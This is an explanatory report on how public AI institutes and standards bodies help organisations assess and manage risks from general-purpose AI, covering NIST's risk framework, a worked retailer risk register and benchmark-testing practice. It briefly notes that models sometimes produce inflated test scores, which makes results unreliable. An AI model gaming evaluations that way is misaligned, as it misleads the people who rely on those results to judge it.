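# How national bodies help organisations assess and manage risks from general-purpose AI

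## General-purpose AI, its risks and the public bodies that advise on them

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, which take in text and produce text, are the best-known kind. The same model may write software for a bank, summarise records for a hospital and answer questions for a shop. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test the most advanced models. These institutes and older standards agencies publish frameworks, test methods, software and advice on monitoring, which organisations can use to assess the AI they build, buy or use.

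### Why these models are hard to assess

A general-purpose model, unlike a kettle, has too many possible uses for a safety test to cover, and its abilities are uneven across them. A high score on law exams gives a shop little reason to trust the same model with refunds. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold in real use. External validity is a common weak point. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, as saying that tests often fail to predict real-world performance. Sometimes the models produce inflated scores, and sometimes the test environment differs too much from the one in which people will use the product.

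A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each next word partly by chance. Small changes to the wording or settings can change the answer too. One good answer in a sales demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a model is reliable, and evaluators often give a model several attempts at each question.

Buyers face a further difficulty because someone else built the model. They usually cannot inspect the training data, and the supplier can change the service after the sale. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, warns evaluators that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that overall scores hardly reveal. A test result may therefore not describe the service that customers use a few months later.

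### Models, systems and who answers for them

A retailer that buys access to a model for its customer-service chat might write instructions for the model, connect it to order records, load the returns policy and add a filter for abusive language. The model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and users is an AI system, or application. A system can fail even if its model is good, for instance by promising refunds from an outdated copy of the returns policy. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* therefore asks evaluators to fit their tests to the domain, the use and the audience. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded that national institutes agree systems need testing, but listed how to test them as an open question.

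Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. An evaluation is a set of tasks that measures a capability or behaviour of a model or system. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable evaluation whose scores can be compared between models. A score is often only one input to a risk estimate. If a model does well on hacking tasks, for example, the likelihood of harm still depends on who can access it, what tools it has and what defences are in place. The score also depends on the evaluator's choices. Evaluators adjust prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do at the level relevant to their question (capability elicitation), and they often have another language model grade the answers (LLM-as-a-judge).

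Managing the risk means deciding what to do about it, such as restricting the system's use, involving a person in its decisions, monitoring it once it is running, or withdrawing it. Post-deployment monitoring means measurement after a system has entered at least partial working use. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) warned that evaluations might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk, and that good governance also needs other abilities.

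Responsibility falls on several parties. The developer builds the model and, according to the UK government, has both the duty to test it for safety and the technical means to fix the problems found. The deployer puts a system into use, choosing the task, the data and the people who will depend on the answers, and is usually best placed to see what happens when customers use it. An organisation that adapts a bought model before putting it into service also takes on some of the developer's work. A third-party evaluator tests the model or the system without the developer's commercial interest, but does not decide whether to release or buy it. Its reports are one form of assurance, meaning evidence from tests, audits or certification that lets others rely on claims about a system. In 2023 there was little assurance for the most advanced models, because most evaluations took place inside the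 leading companies and outsiders could not verify the results.

### The public bodies

In the United States the main source of help is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST houses a centre for testing advanced AI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, "super intelligence" being the current administration's term for AI in general. CAISSI is industry's main contact point in the US government for testing, and its own evaluations concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI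 in May, along with renegotiated versions of 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Other organisations can get involved through NIST's AI consortium. In May NIST (2026) invited letters of interest from any organisation with relevant technical capabilities, on a first-come, first-served basis.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with more than 100 technical staff. Its founding document stated that it would not be a regulator, designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions, so a company cannot correctly cite an AISI test as approval of its system.

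The *About us* page of Australia's newer AI Safety Institute gives its goals as testing new models and applications, supporting regulators, and shaping AI development and governance in Australia's interests. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also lists guidance for businesses, partly through the National AI Centre. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* presents results from international tests of models across languages and of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. For the Canadian and French institutes, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises recent advice.

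| Body | Mandate | Main audience | What it offers organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI (US) | Measurement science and help with voluntary standards; CAISSI tests models for national-security risks | Developers and evaluators; for NIST's frameworks, any organisation | The AI Risk Management Framework, testing guidance, published model assessments |
| AI Security Institute and DSIT (UK) | AISI researches the risks of advanced AI for governments; DSIT makes policy | Governments, developers, expert evaluators | Inspect (testing software) and research findings; from DSIT, a portfolio of assurance techniques |
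| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Singapore AISI | IMDA regulates and promotes the digital sector; the institute works on the science of testing | Companies that deploy applications, and their testers | A Starter Kit for testing applications; advice on testing whole systems |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research on the safety of advanced AI | Evaluators | Advice on which methods and results to disclose |
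| Australia’s AI Safety Institute | Testing, and technical advice to government | Ministers and regulators; businesses through the National AI Centre | Guidance on AI risks and on evaluation |
| Japan AISI | Research and guidance on evaluating AI safety | Developers and evaluators | Reports on tests of languages and agents |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Research and testing | Developers and evaluators | Joint tests with Singapore of whether agents leak data |
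| INESIA (France) | Evaluation and security of AI | Evaluators with limited means | Advice on what to test first |
| EU AI Office | Supervision of the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Developers | A Code of Practice and guidance on legal duties |

As the "main audience" column shows, most of these bodies write for people who already test models or for the companies that build them. IMDA's Starter Kit is the clearest exception, because it starts from the application that a company is about to release to users.

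### The Network and its change of name

Ten of the jurisdictions active in this field belong to what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). They are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. India has a comparable institute but does not belong to the Network.

The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Before its first meeting, in San Francisco, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that members seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The members later chose a narrower focus. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, they adopted the present name, and the UK government's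 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), but the work itself changed less than the headline suggests, because the joint exercises on languages and agents had already been about test methods.

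In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, on automated evaluations of language models. The document builds on a NIST draft, and Australia's industry department passed it on to evaluators and organisations the same month. Much of the advice spreads this way, with one agency drafting it, the group adapting it and members republishing it at home. The members do not all have the same aims, though. In February NIST (2026) wrote that its centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

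### Advice, standards and law

Nearly everything in the table's last column is advice. Organisations may follow all, some or none of it, and no inspector checks whether they do.

A standards body agrees the text of a technical standard through a set procedure, ideally with requirements precise enough for an outsider to check whether an organisation meets them. Standards are voluntary unless a customer writes one into a contract or a legislature refers to one in a statute. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can penalise those who break it.

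These categories overlap. NIST issues guidelines and also helps industry develop voluntary standards. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet duties under a binding law. Setting up an institute does not transfer legal responsibility. In Australia, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing agencies and regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and the institute gives them independent advice.

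### The 2026 dispute over British access

A weakness of voluntary cooperation is that developers can choose not to submit a model for testing. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of US organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model that week.

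An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and to make US systems secure before partners received the models.

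On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the interval between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was probably longer, around five weeks counting from the model's release.

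AISI could do little about it in the meantime. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill. The episode showed that it also needs the tolerance of the developers' own government. A British hospital or bank that hopes to read AISI's findings before adopting a new American model cannot be sure there will be any. It may not get the model either, as the US had imposed an export ban on the previous generation of Mythos over the summer, which it later lifted. Frameworks, testing software and monitoring advice are less exposed to these decisions, because an institute can produce them without seeing a model before its release.

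### Research tools and routine practices

Free and competent advice may still change little inside an organisation. The AI Security Institute is a leading public body, and the 2026 entries in its *Updates on AISI's work* include a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological software from a published paper, an assessment of the Kimi K3 model's hacking ability, and optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimates are stable enough. A professional evaluator can use all of this, but the manager of a customer-service department would struggle to apply it.

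An expert uses a research tool to answer a question once, whereas a routine practice has a person responsible for it, a schedule, a threshold and a set response when the threshold is crossed. Restaurant kitchens have checked their fridges this way for decades. A named cook reads the thermometer every morning and throws the food out if the temperature is above the safe limit. The cook does not need to be a microbiologist, because someone with that knowledge has already set the limit.

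Each of these parts takes some work to supply for general-purpose AI. Ownership is unclear when the developer, the deployer and an outside evaluator can each assume that another is checking. The schedule matters because a provider may change the model between tests. Thresholds are perhaps the hardest part, and the Network's guidance does not help with them because NAAIMES places the interpretation of results outside its scope. There is some advice on consequences. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, INESIA recommends that evaluators first establish which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. The retailer, for example, could agree before launch on the error rate at which human staff would take over the assistant's conversations.

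## Risk management frameworks and how an organisation applies them

A risk management framework is an organised set of tasks for finding risks, estimating them, deciding what to do about them and checking later whether the decision was right. The best-known one for AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector.

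### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The functions contain 72 subcategories in total, each a short description of something the organisation should have in place. NIST does not assign the subcategories to job titles, and it says they are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence. A small firm may choose the ones it has the resources for. Most users would start with govern and go on to map. The companion Playbook suggests practical actions for each subcategory.

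Govern concerns the whole organisation, so senior leaders act first. They accept responsibility for decisions about AI risk, assign the work and arrange training. The resulting documents are an AI policy, a list of roles and an inventory of the AI systems in use. The leaders can then decide how much attention each system needs. At the retailer introduced earlier, the directors might make the head of customer service responsible for the assistant and scrutinise it more closely than a tool that tidies up meeting notes. Govern also includes a plan for the failure of a supplier's system and a procedure for retiring AI safely, which a company that rents its model by subscription can easily forget.

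Mapping is done by people who know how the business will use the system. At the retailer, these are the product manager, a lawyer and some of the staff who currently answer customers. NIST also recommends consulting people outside the team, such as customers. The group records the system's purpose, users, limits and bought-in components, and the likelihood and size of each possible impact. It also records the organisation's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept to achieve its goals. The organisation then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. The retailer might decide that the assistant may explain refunds but not grant them, or that a better search page would meet the need without AI.

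In the measure function, testers look for evidence about the risks on that list, starting with the most significant. NIST wants regular assessments to involve experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both. The test report gives the test questions, metrics and tools, and shows how the system performs in conditions similar to real use. It should also list any risks that the team could not measure. Managers can then judge whether the remaining risk is within the tolerance set during mapping.

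Under Manage, someone with authority over the system uses the findings to decide whether it does its job and should go ahead, then chooses a response to each important risk. The organisation can reduce the risk, transfer it (through insurance, for example), avoid it by dropping the use, or accept it. It records these responses in a treatment plan, which many organisations keep in a risk register, a running list of risks with an owner and a response for each. The plan should specify who can switch the system off and how staff will deal with unforeseen problems. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the retailer has to return to its map and check whether the old answers are still correct.

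### The Generative AI Profile and the 2026 revision

NIST wrote the framework before most companies had used a chatbot, and it applies equally to credit scoring and language models. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement on systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes twelve risks that such systems create or worsen, including leaks of personal data, help with weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods, such as an invented refund policy. NIST suggests actions for each risk, more than 200 in all, and ties each action to a subcategory of the main framework.

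This gives the retailer a more specific starting list than the framework alone, but the list is long. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) observed that the actions may require experience in governance, system design and testing, and few customer-service departments have all of these. The profile also does not set a limit on how many confabulations a company should accept.

NIST had planned a formal review of the main framework by 2028, but it is already revising it for political reasons. In a notice added to the online edition, NIST (2023) explains that the White House directed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction affects at least one whole category of the govern function, which deals with workforce diversity.

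On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The changes are modest for an organisation that already uses the first version. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories and is compatible with version 1.0. It covers generative AI and agents in more detail, explains more clearly who does what, and places more emphasis on the benefits of AI. The draft is open for comment until 8 February 2027, so version 1.0 remains the finished text for now.

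NIST has not made a comparable revision to the Generative AI Profile. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, updated in 2026, still lists the July 2024 document, along with an April 2026 concept note for another profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water. A company starting today can therefore use the 2023 and 2024 texts with little risk of wasted work.

### Help for developers, smaller firms and adopters

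Other bodies have adapted this material for narrower audiences. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote the most demanding version at the University of California, Berkeley, for companies that build the models. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* follows NIST's subcategories and also draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk.

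The main difference from NIST is that Barrett and colleagues' Berkeley profile marks some steps as the least a user should do, whereas NIST lets users choose freely among the subcategories. A developer should set limits on unacceptable risk, identify foreseeable misuse, consider whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and have testers attack the model in search of dangerous abilities. The developer should revisit these steps at each major go/no-go decision and keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet.

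For a chain of companies, the most useful of these steps is the rule that each organisation takes on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act, or substantially more than the others. The model's developer should therefore test for help with cyberattacks, which the retailer cannot do well, and the retailer should check answers about refunds, because the developer has never seen its returns policy. Barrett and colleagues say that their profile lacks some of the guidance that applications in particular industries need. The retailer would mostly use the profile to decide what to ask its supplier.

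Britain's AI Management Essentials is a self-assessment questionnaire from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), intended mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. DSIT drew the questions from the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. They cover a firm's internal processes, its handling of risks and its communication with staff and users. Examples include whether the firm keeps a record of its AI systems and whether people have a way to report problems. DSIT designed the questionnaire to give each firm that finishes it a rating for each part and a list of improvements to make.

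DSIT published the tool as a consultation draft in November 2024, with possible uses in public purchasing in mind, and the consultation closed in January 2025. A firm should treat the tool's questions as a draft unless DSIT has confirmed a final version. By answering them, a firm can still find out in an afternoon that it lacks a policy or that nobody has been given responsibility. It can't use them to check whether a chatbot gives correct answers, because they cover the firm's management and the firm answers them itself.

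Australia has gone furthest in writing guidance for organisations that use AI but don't build it. In October 2025 its National AI Centre published the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which replaced the ten "guardrails" of a 2024 voluntary standard with six practices that condense them: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short edition for organisations new to AI and a longer one for technical and governance staff, along with templates for an AI policy and a register of AI systems. Like NIST, it leaves each organisation to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

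### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An organisation cannot be certified against any of these documents, but it can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its work with AI. An outside auditor checks these arrangements against the standard, and the certification body issues a certificate if they meet it. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified against it.

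The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, which may be a single division or service. It does not certify that a model is safe or accurate, that a product has passed a particular test, or that the company obeys the law. If the retailer held one, the auditor would have looked for a risk assessment, a responsible person and evidence of regular reviews. The standard has no maximum rate of false refund answers. A buyer who sees the certificate on a supplier's website should check whether the scope includes the service on offer, and still ask for test results.

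ISO/IEC 42001 is also harder to apply to general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 mainly address narrow AI, built for one purpose. An organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 is expected to work out its role, such as producer, provider or customer. A company that buys a general model, adapts it and sells the result may have all three roles, and the paper found little guidance on where to draw the boundaries between them.

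### The retailer's risk register

The assistant handles 20,000 conversations a month, and the team worries most that it will tell a customer about a refund policy that does not exist. Nobody has tested how often this happens. Staff guess that it will happen in 1% of conversations and that each case will cost £30 on average, in goodwill payments and staff time. That makes 200 cases and £6,000 a month.

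The risk is stated in pounds because the directors have to compare it with theft, late deliveries and the retailer's other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft advice that encourages organisations to describe technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), uses the risk registers that technical teams keep to build a risk profile of the whole enterprise. The retailer's entry might look like this.

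| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant states a refund policy that does not exist |
| Scope | All customer conversations with the assistant, 20,000 a month |
| Possible causes | The model invents a rule; the loaded returns policy is out of date; the supplier changes the model |
| Safeguards in place | Current returns policy loaded; instructions not to promise exceptions |
| Likelihood | 1% of conversations, or 200 cases a month (staff guess, no test yet) |
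| Severity | £30 a case on average |
| Estimated cost | £6,000 a month |
| Left out of the estimate | Losses to customers, legal claims, damage to reputation |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Threshold | 2% of conversations, equal to 400 cases or £12,000 a month; approved by the finance director |
| Response now | Reduce the risk: test the assistant before launch and replace the guess with a measured rate |
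| Response at the threshold | Human staff take over refund conversations until a new test shows a rate below 2% |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the retailer changes its returns policy |
| Version | 1, opened on 1 December 2026 |

The less obvious rows follow a recommendation by Ziosi and colleagues that a register record its scope, its assumptions, how the team identified each risk and any later changes. Without the words "staff guess", a director reading the entry in March could easily mistake the £6,000 for a finding. The scope matters because the 1% refers to conversations of every kind. A tester who asks only about refunds will probably find a higher rate in the same assistant, and that rate is not directly comparable with the 2% threshold.

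The monthly total is the number of conversations per month multiplied by the failure rate and the cost per case. The retailer can count the conversations and check the £30 cost against past refund disputes. If the true cost is anywhere from £20 to £40, a 1% failure rate gives a monthly total between £4,000 and £8,000, well under the threshold. The retailer has no similar way to check the failure rate, and changing that rate can change the decision.

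| Failure rate | Cases a month | Cost a month | What the register requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 | £1,200 | Assistant keeps refund conversations |
| 1% (the guess) | 200 | £6,000 | Assistant keeps refund conversations |
| 2% | 400 | £12,000 | Staff take over |
| 5% | 1,000 | £30,000 | Staff take over |

Before a test, any of these rates is plausible. The highest cost is 25 times the lowest, and the retailer is in the second row only because of its staff's guess. Even if everything else in the register were perfect, with a diligent owner and a punctual review, the company might still let the assistant handle refunds when it should not.

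Even with a better failure rate, the estimate would miss some harm to customers. An invented policy can be harsher than the real one. A customer who is wrongly told that sale items are never refundable may give up, which saves the retailer money. NIST counts harm to individuals and society as well as to the organisation, but a register that adds up only the company's own costs will miss this customer. The average also assumes that errors occur at a steady rate. If someone loads last year's returns policy, the assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and a month's worth of cases could arrive in a day or two.

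### From test results to risk estimates

An organisation could test the assistant instead of guessing, but the test score would be only one input to a risk estimate. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for the most capable general-purpose models. They concluded that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", and found limited guidance on how to turn those results into a risk estimate.

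If a supplier advertises a benchmark score of 98% for a retailer's customer-service assistant, the retailer cannot enter the other 2% in its risk register as the failure rate. The benchmark's questions are not its customers' questions, and the benchmark does not include the retailer's own instructions and returns policy. Errors also differ in severity, and a wrong answer about opening hours costs the retailer almost nothing. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) warns that the developer's risk metrics may not match those of the company that deploys the system, and that the developer may not disclose how it arrived at them. Testing the assistant itself would give a much better estimate, but someone would still have to judge whether the test conversations resemble real ones, how many customers act on a false answer and what each case costs.

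Developers of advanced models face a much wider gap. Older industries state their limits in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require stronger safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such a threshold shows that harm is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The retailer's 2% is cruder than the aviation figure but is the same kind of limit, since it counts bad outcomes and puts a price on them.

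Researchers have begun to develop ways to estimate risk from benchmark scores. In one method the paper describes, analysts choose a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking small firms with ransomware. They break each scenario into stages and estimate how often each stage would succeed without AI. Then they use benchmark scores to help estimate how much a model would raise those odds, and combine the stages into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk. It improves on inferring a risk level directly from a test score, but analysts still rely heavily on judgement to link a score to a criminal's odds of success, and for rare disasters there may be no historical data to correct that judgement.

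Ziosi and colleagues note that quantitative scores can also hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, as the retailer's £6,000 figure would if it reached the board without its label. Some AI companies avoid absolute figures by estimating marginal risk, the difference that a new model makes compared with a baseline. The retailer could do the same by asking whether the assistant invents more policies than its human staff do. NIST recommends using a human baseline where AI takes over human work, though it acknowledges that one is hard to construct. But if the baseline moves, so that each new model only has to be about as risky as the last one or a competitor's, total risk can rise gradually without anyone exceeding a limit.

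Defenders of flexible frameworks have a good reply to part of this criticism, because acceptable risk depends on the use. An invented rule about returning shoes is a nuisance, while an invented dose in a hospital could kill. A single official limit would be too strict for the shop or too lax for the hospital. NIST therefore does not prescribe risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist and to define a reasonable tolerance where they do not. A fixed formula for converting test scores would also become outdated as models and tests change. Organisations still need a way to act on risks they cannot yet measure, since these may be high or low. Under the framework, the team records the risk, assigns it an owner and states what it has not measured, which in the retailer's case leads someone to run a test.

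The reply is strongest for organisations like the retailer, whose failures are frequent, inexpensive and fairly easy to count. With 20,000 conversations a month, the retailer can correct a bad guess quickly. The reply is much weaker for a developer worried about a rare catastrophe, who cannot wait for cases to accumulate. NIST itself concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the problem of setting tolerances remains unsolved.

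NIST could leave organisations to decide how much risk to accept, such as the finance director's 2%, and still publish worked examples of how to estimate it. The examples, for a shop, a clinic and a bank, would start from a test result and end with a range of likely harm. Two retailers with different appetites for risk could use the same example. At present each organisation has to invent its own way of getting from test result to likely harm, and a company without a statistician will probably go on guessing.

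## Testing a model: practice, statistics and reporting

In an automated evaluation, software marks the model's answers, which is usually cheaper than paying experts to do it. NAAIMES expects automated evaluations to be among the first tests a new evaluator runs. Two public guides cover the method in detail. NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) in January 2026, and the Network's best-practice document followed in July.

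NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is written mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. NIST collected comments until 31 March. In July NAAIMES still cited the text as an initial public draft, so evaluators should treat its details as provisional. NAAIMES's own document, for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, gives more help with capability elicitation than the NIST draft and refers readers to that draft for much of the rest.

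### From a question to a benchmark

An evaluator first decides why the test is necessary, for example to compare two models or to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks. The evaluator then defines the construct, meaning the specific ability to measure. "Answering graduate-level science questions" is narrow enough to test, while "scientific intelligence" is too broad. NAAIMES also recommends that the definition list what it leaves out and that evaluators measure each component separately. For example, if the science questions are in French, a low score could mean that the model doesn't know the science or that it doesn't understand French well enough.

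After defining the construct, the evaluator surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of their questions, and notes whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. A multiple-choice exam, for example, tests whether a model can pick the right answer from several, which is only indirect evidence of how well it will answer chemists' open questions. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time, or involve a person.

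A well-chosen benchmark can still be useless if it is too easy or too hard for the models being tested. When the best models all score near the top, which is called saturation, the benchmark no longer separates them. If five models score between 96% and 98%, a few mistakes in the answer key could decide their order. A benchmark that is far too hard also fails to separate models, because they all score near the bottom. Human scores on the same questions help show whether 10% is a poor result or a remarkable one.

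The other fault is contamination. A model that met the questions during training may remember the answers, which makes its score a poor guide to how it will do on new questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, suggests keeping some questions private and comparing the model's scores on the public and private sets. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that gets 92% on the public questions and 78% on the private ones has probably seen the public ones before. Some benchmark developers also put distinctive codes, called canary strings, in their published files to help detect the files in training data. ISED notes that it is still hard to keep anything public out of a training set.

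Convenience can also distort the choice. NAAIMES warns that automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score over the one the evaluator cares about. For example, checking whether a model names the right chemical is much simpler than checking whether its explanation would help a student. Evaluators should therefore decide explicitly whether to automate the marking.

### The protocol and capability elicitation

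The evaluation protocol sets out the full procedure for a test, from choosing the questions and wording the prompts to querying the model and scoring its answers. It has to fit the budget, and it should resemble the intended use as far as practical. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to have external validity.

Comparisons between models need the same marking criteria and the same graders. Whether to use the same prompt depends on the aim. An evaluator studying the effect of a particular prompt should keep it constant. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a shared prompt may suit one model and handicap another, so NAAIMES accepts different prompts for different models. But if an evaluator spends two days improving one model's prompt and an hour on another's, the results will partly reflect the difference in effort.

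Capability elicitation consists of small experiments. The evaluator rewords an ambiguous instruction, changes the format or allows the model more reasoning, and records each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. When to stop depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability wants to know roughly the most the model can do, and may switch off its safeguards. An evaluator testing a model for use in a shop or a library wants to know how well it will perform under the settings its users will have.

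A model's score can depend on details that are easy to overlook. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of words, but answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests from different customers. Providers may also serve the same model with different limits on text length, or store its internal numbers less precisely to save memory. The evaluator should record these details along with the model's version.

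A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how evaluators combine the results. Suppose a model succeeds in 70% of independent attempts at a task. Over five attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 17% chance of succeeding every time. Pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep one that works. It would badly mislead a company that sends the first answer straight to a customer, because that answer has only a 70% chance of being right.

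### Splitting the questions

During elicitation, an evaluator who tries enough prompts will find one that scores well partly by luck. Suppose 30 prompts all have a true success rate of 80%, and the evaluator tries each on 50 questions. If the results varied independently, the best prompt would on average score about 90%. When prompts are tested on the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which usually makes the inflation smaller, but choosing the highest score still biases the result upwards.

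NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and recommends splitting the questions into three sets. The evaluator studies an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 questions to see how the model behaves, then tries out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the evaluator leaves unread during tuning and uses only once, for the final score. With 200 questions, the sets might contain 4, 150 and 46.

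The tuning and evaluation sets must not overlap. If a question appears in both, the evaluator has already adjusted the prompt to suit it, and the final score no longer measures how the model handles new questions. Near-copies cause the same problem, so all rewordings of a question belong in the same set.

NAAIMES adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. A few hundred questions may be plenty for choosing a prompt, so an evaluator with 10,000 has no reason to use 7,000 for tuning and can keep most for the final score. With 100 questions, the suggested split leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score. An evaluator with so few might do better to try fewer prompts, tune on another benchmark or skip tuning.

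### Checking a judge against people

If a question has one correct number or word as its answer, a simple program can mark it. For longer answers, evaluators often use an LLM to mark them against a rubric that sets out the criteria for each mark, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The LLM can make mistakes, so NAAIMES recommends checking its marks against human ones on a representative sample.

People should mark the sample without seeing the judge's marks. The evaluator then looks at the kinds of disagreement as well as their number. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time while detecting no errors. Having two people mark some of the same answers is also worthwhile, because a judge cannot be expected to match a standard on which people disagree.

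The human marks can also correct the score. Say the judge passes 85% of 1,000 answers, and people mark 100 of them, chosen at random. In this sample the judge passes 86 and people pass 80, so the judge's pass rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 from 85 gives an estimate of 79%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, one of the techniques that NAAIMES mentions. It uses all the judge's marks and corrects their bias with the human ones. The margin of error has to allow for uncertainty in both sets of marks.

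*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, free software that makes this correction, and cites evidence that the method performs poorly with very few human marks. A spot check of five answers may reveal a broken rubric, but it is too small to justify adjusting the score.

### Running the test and reading the logs

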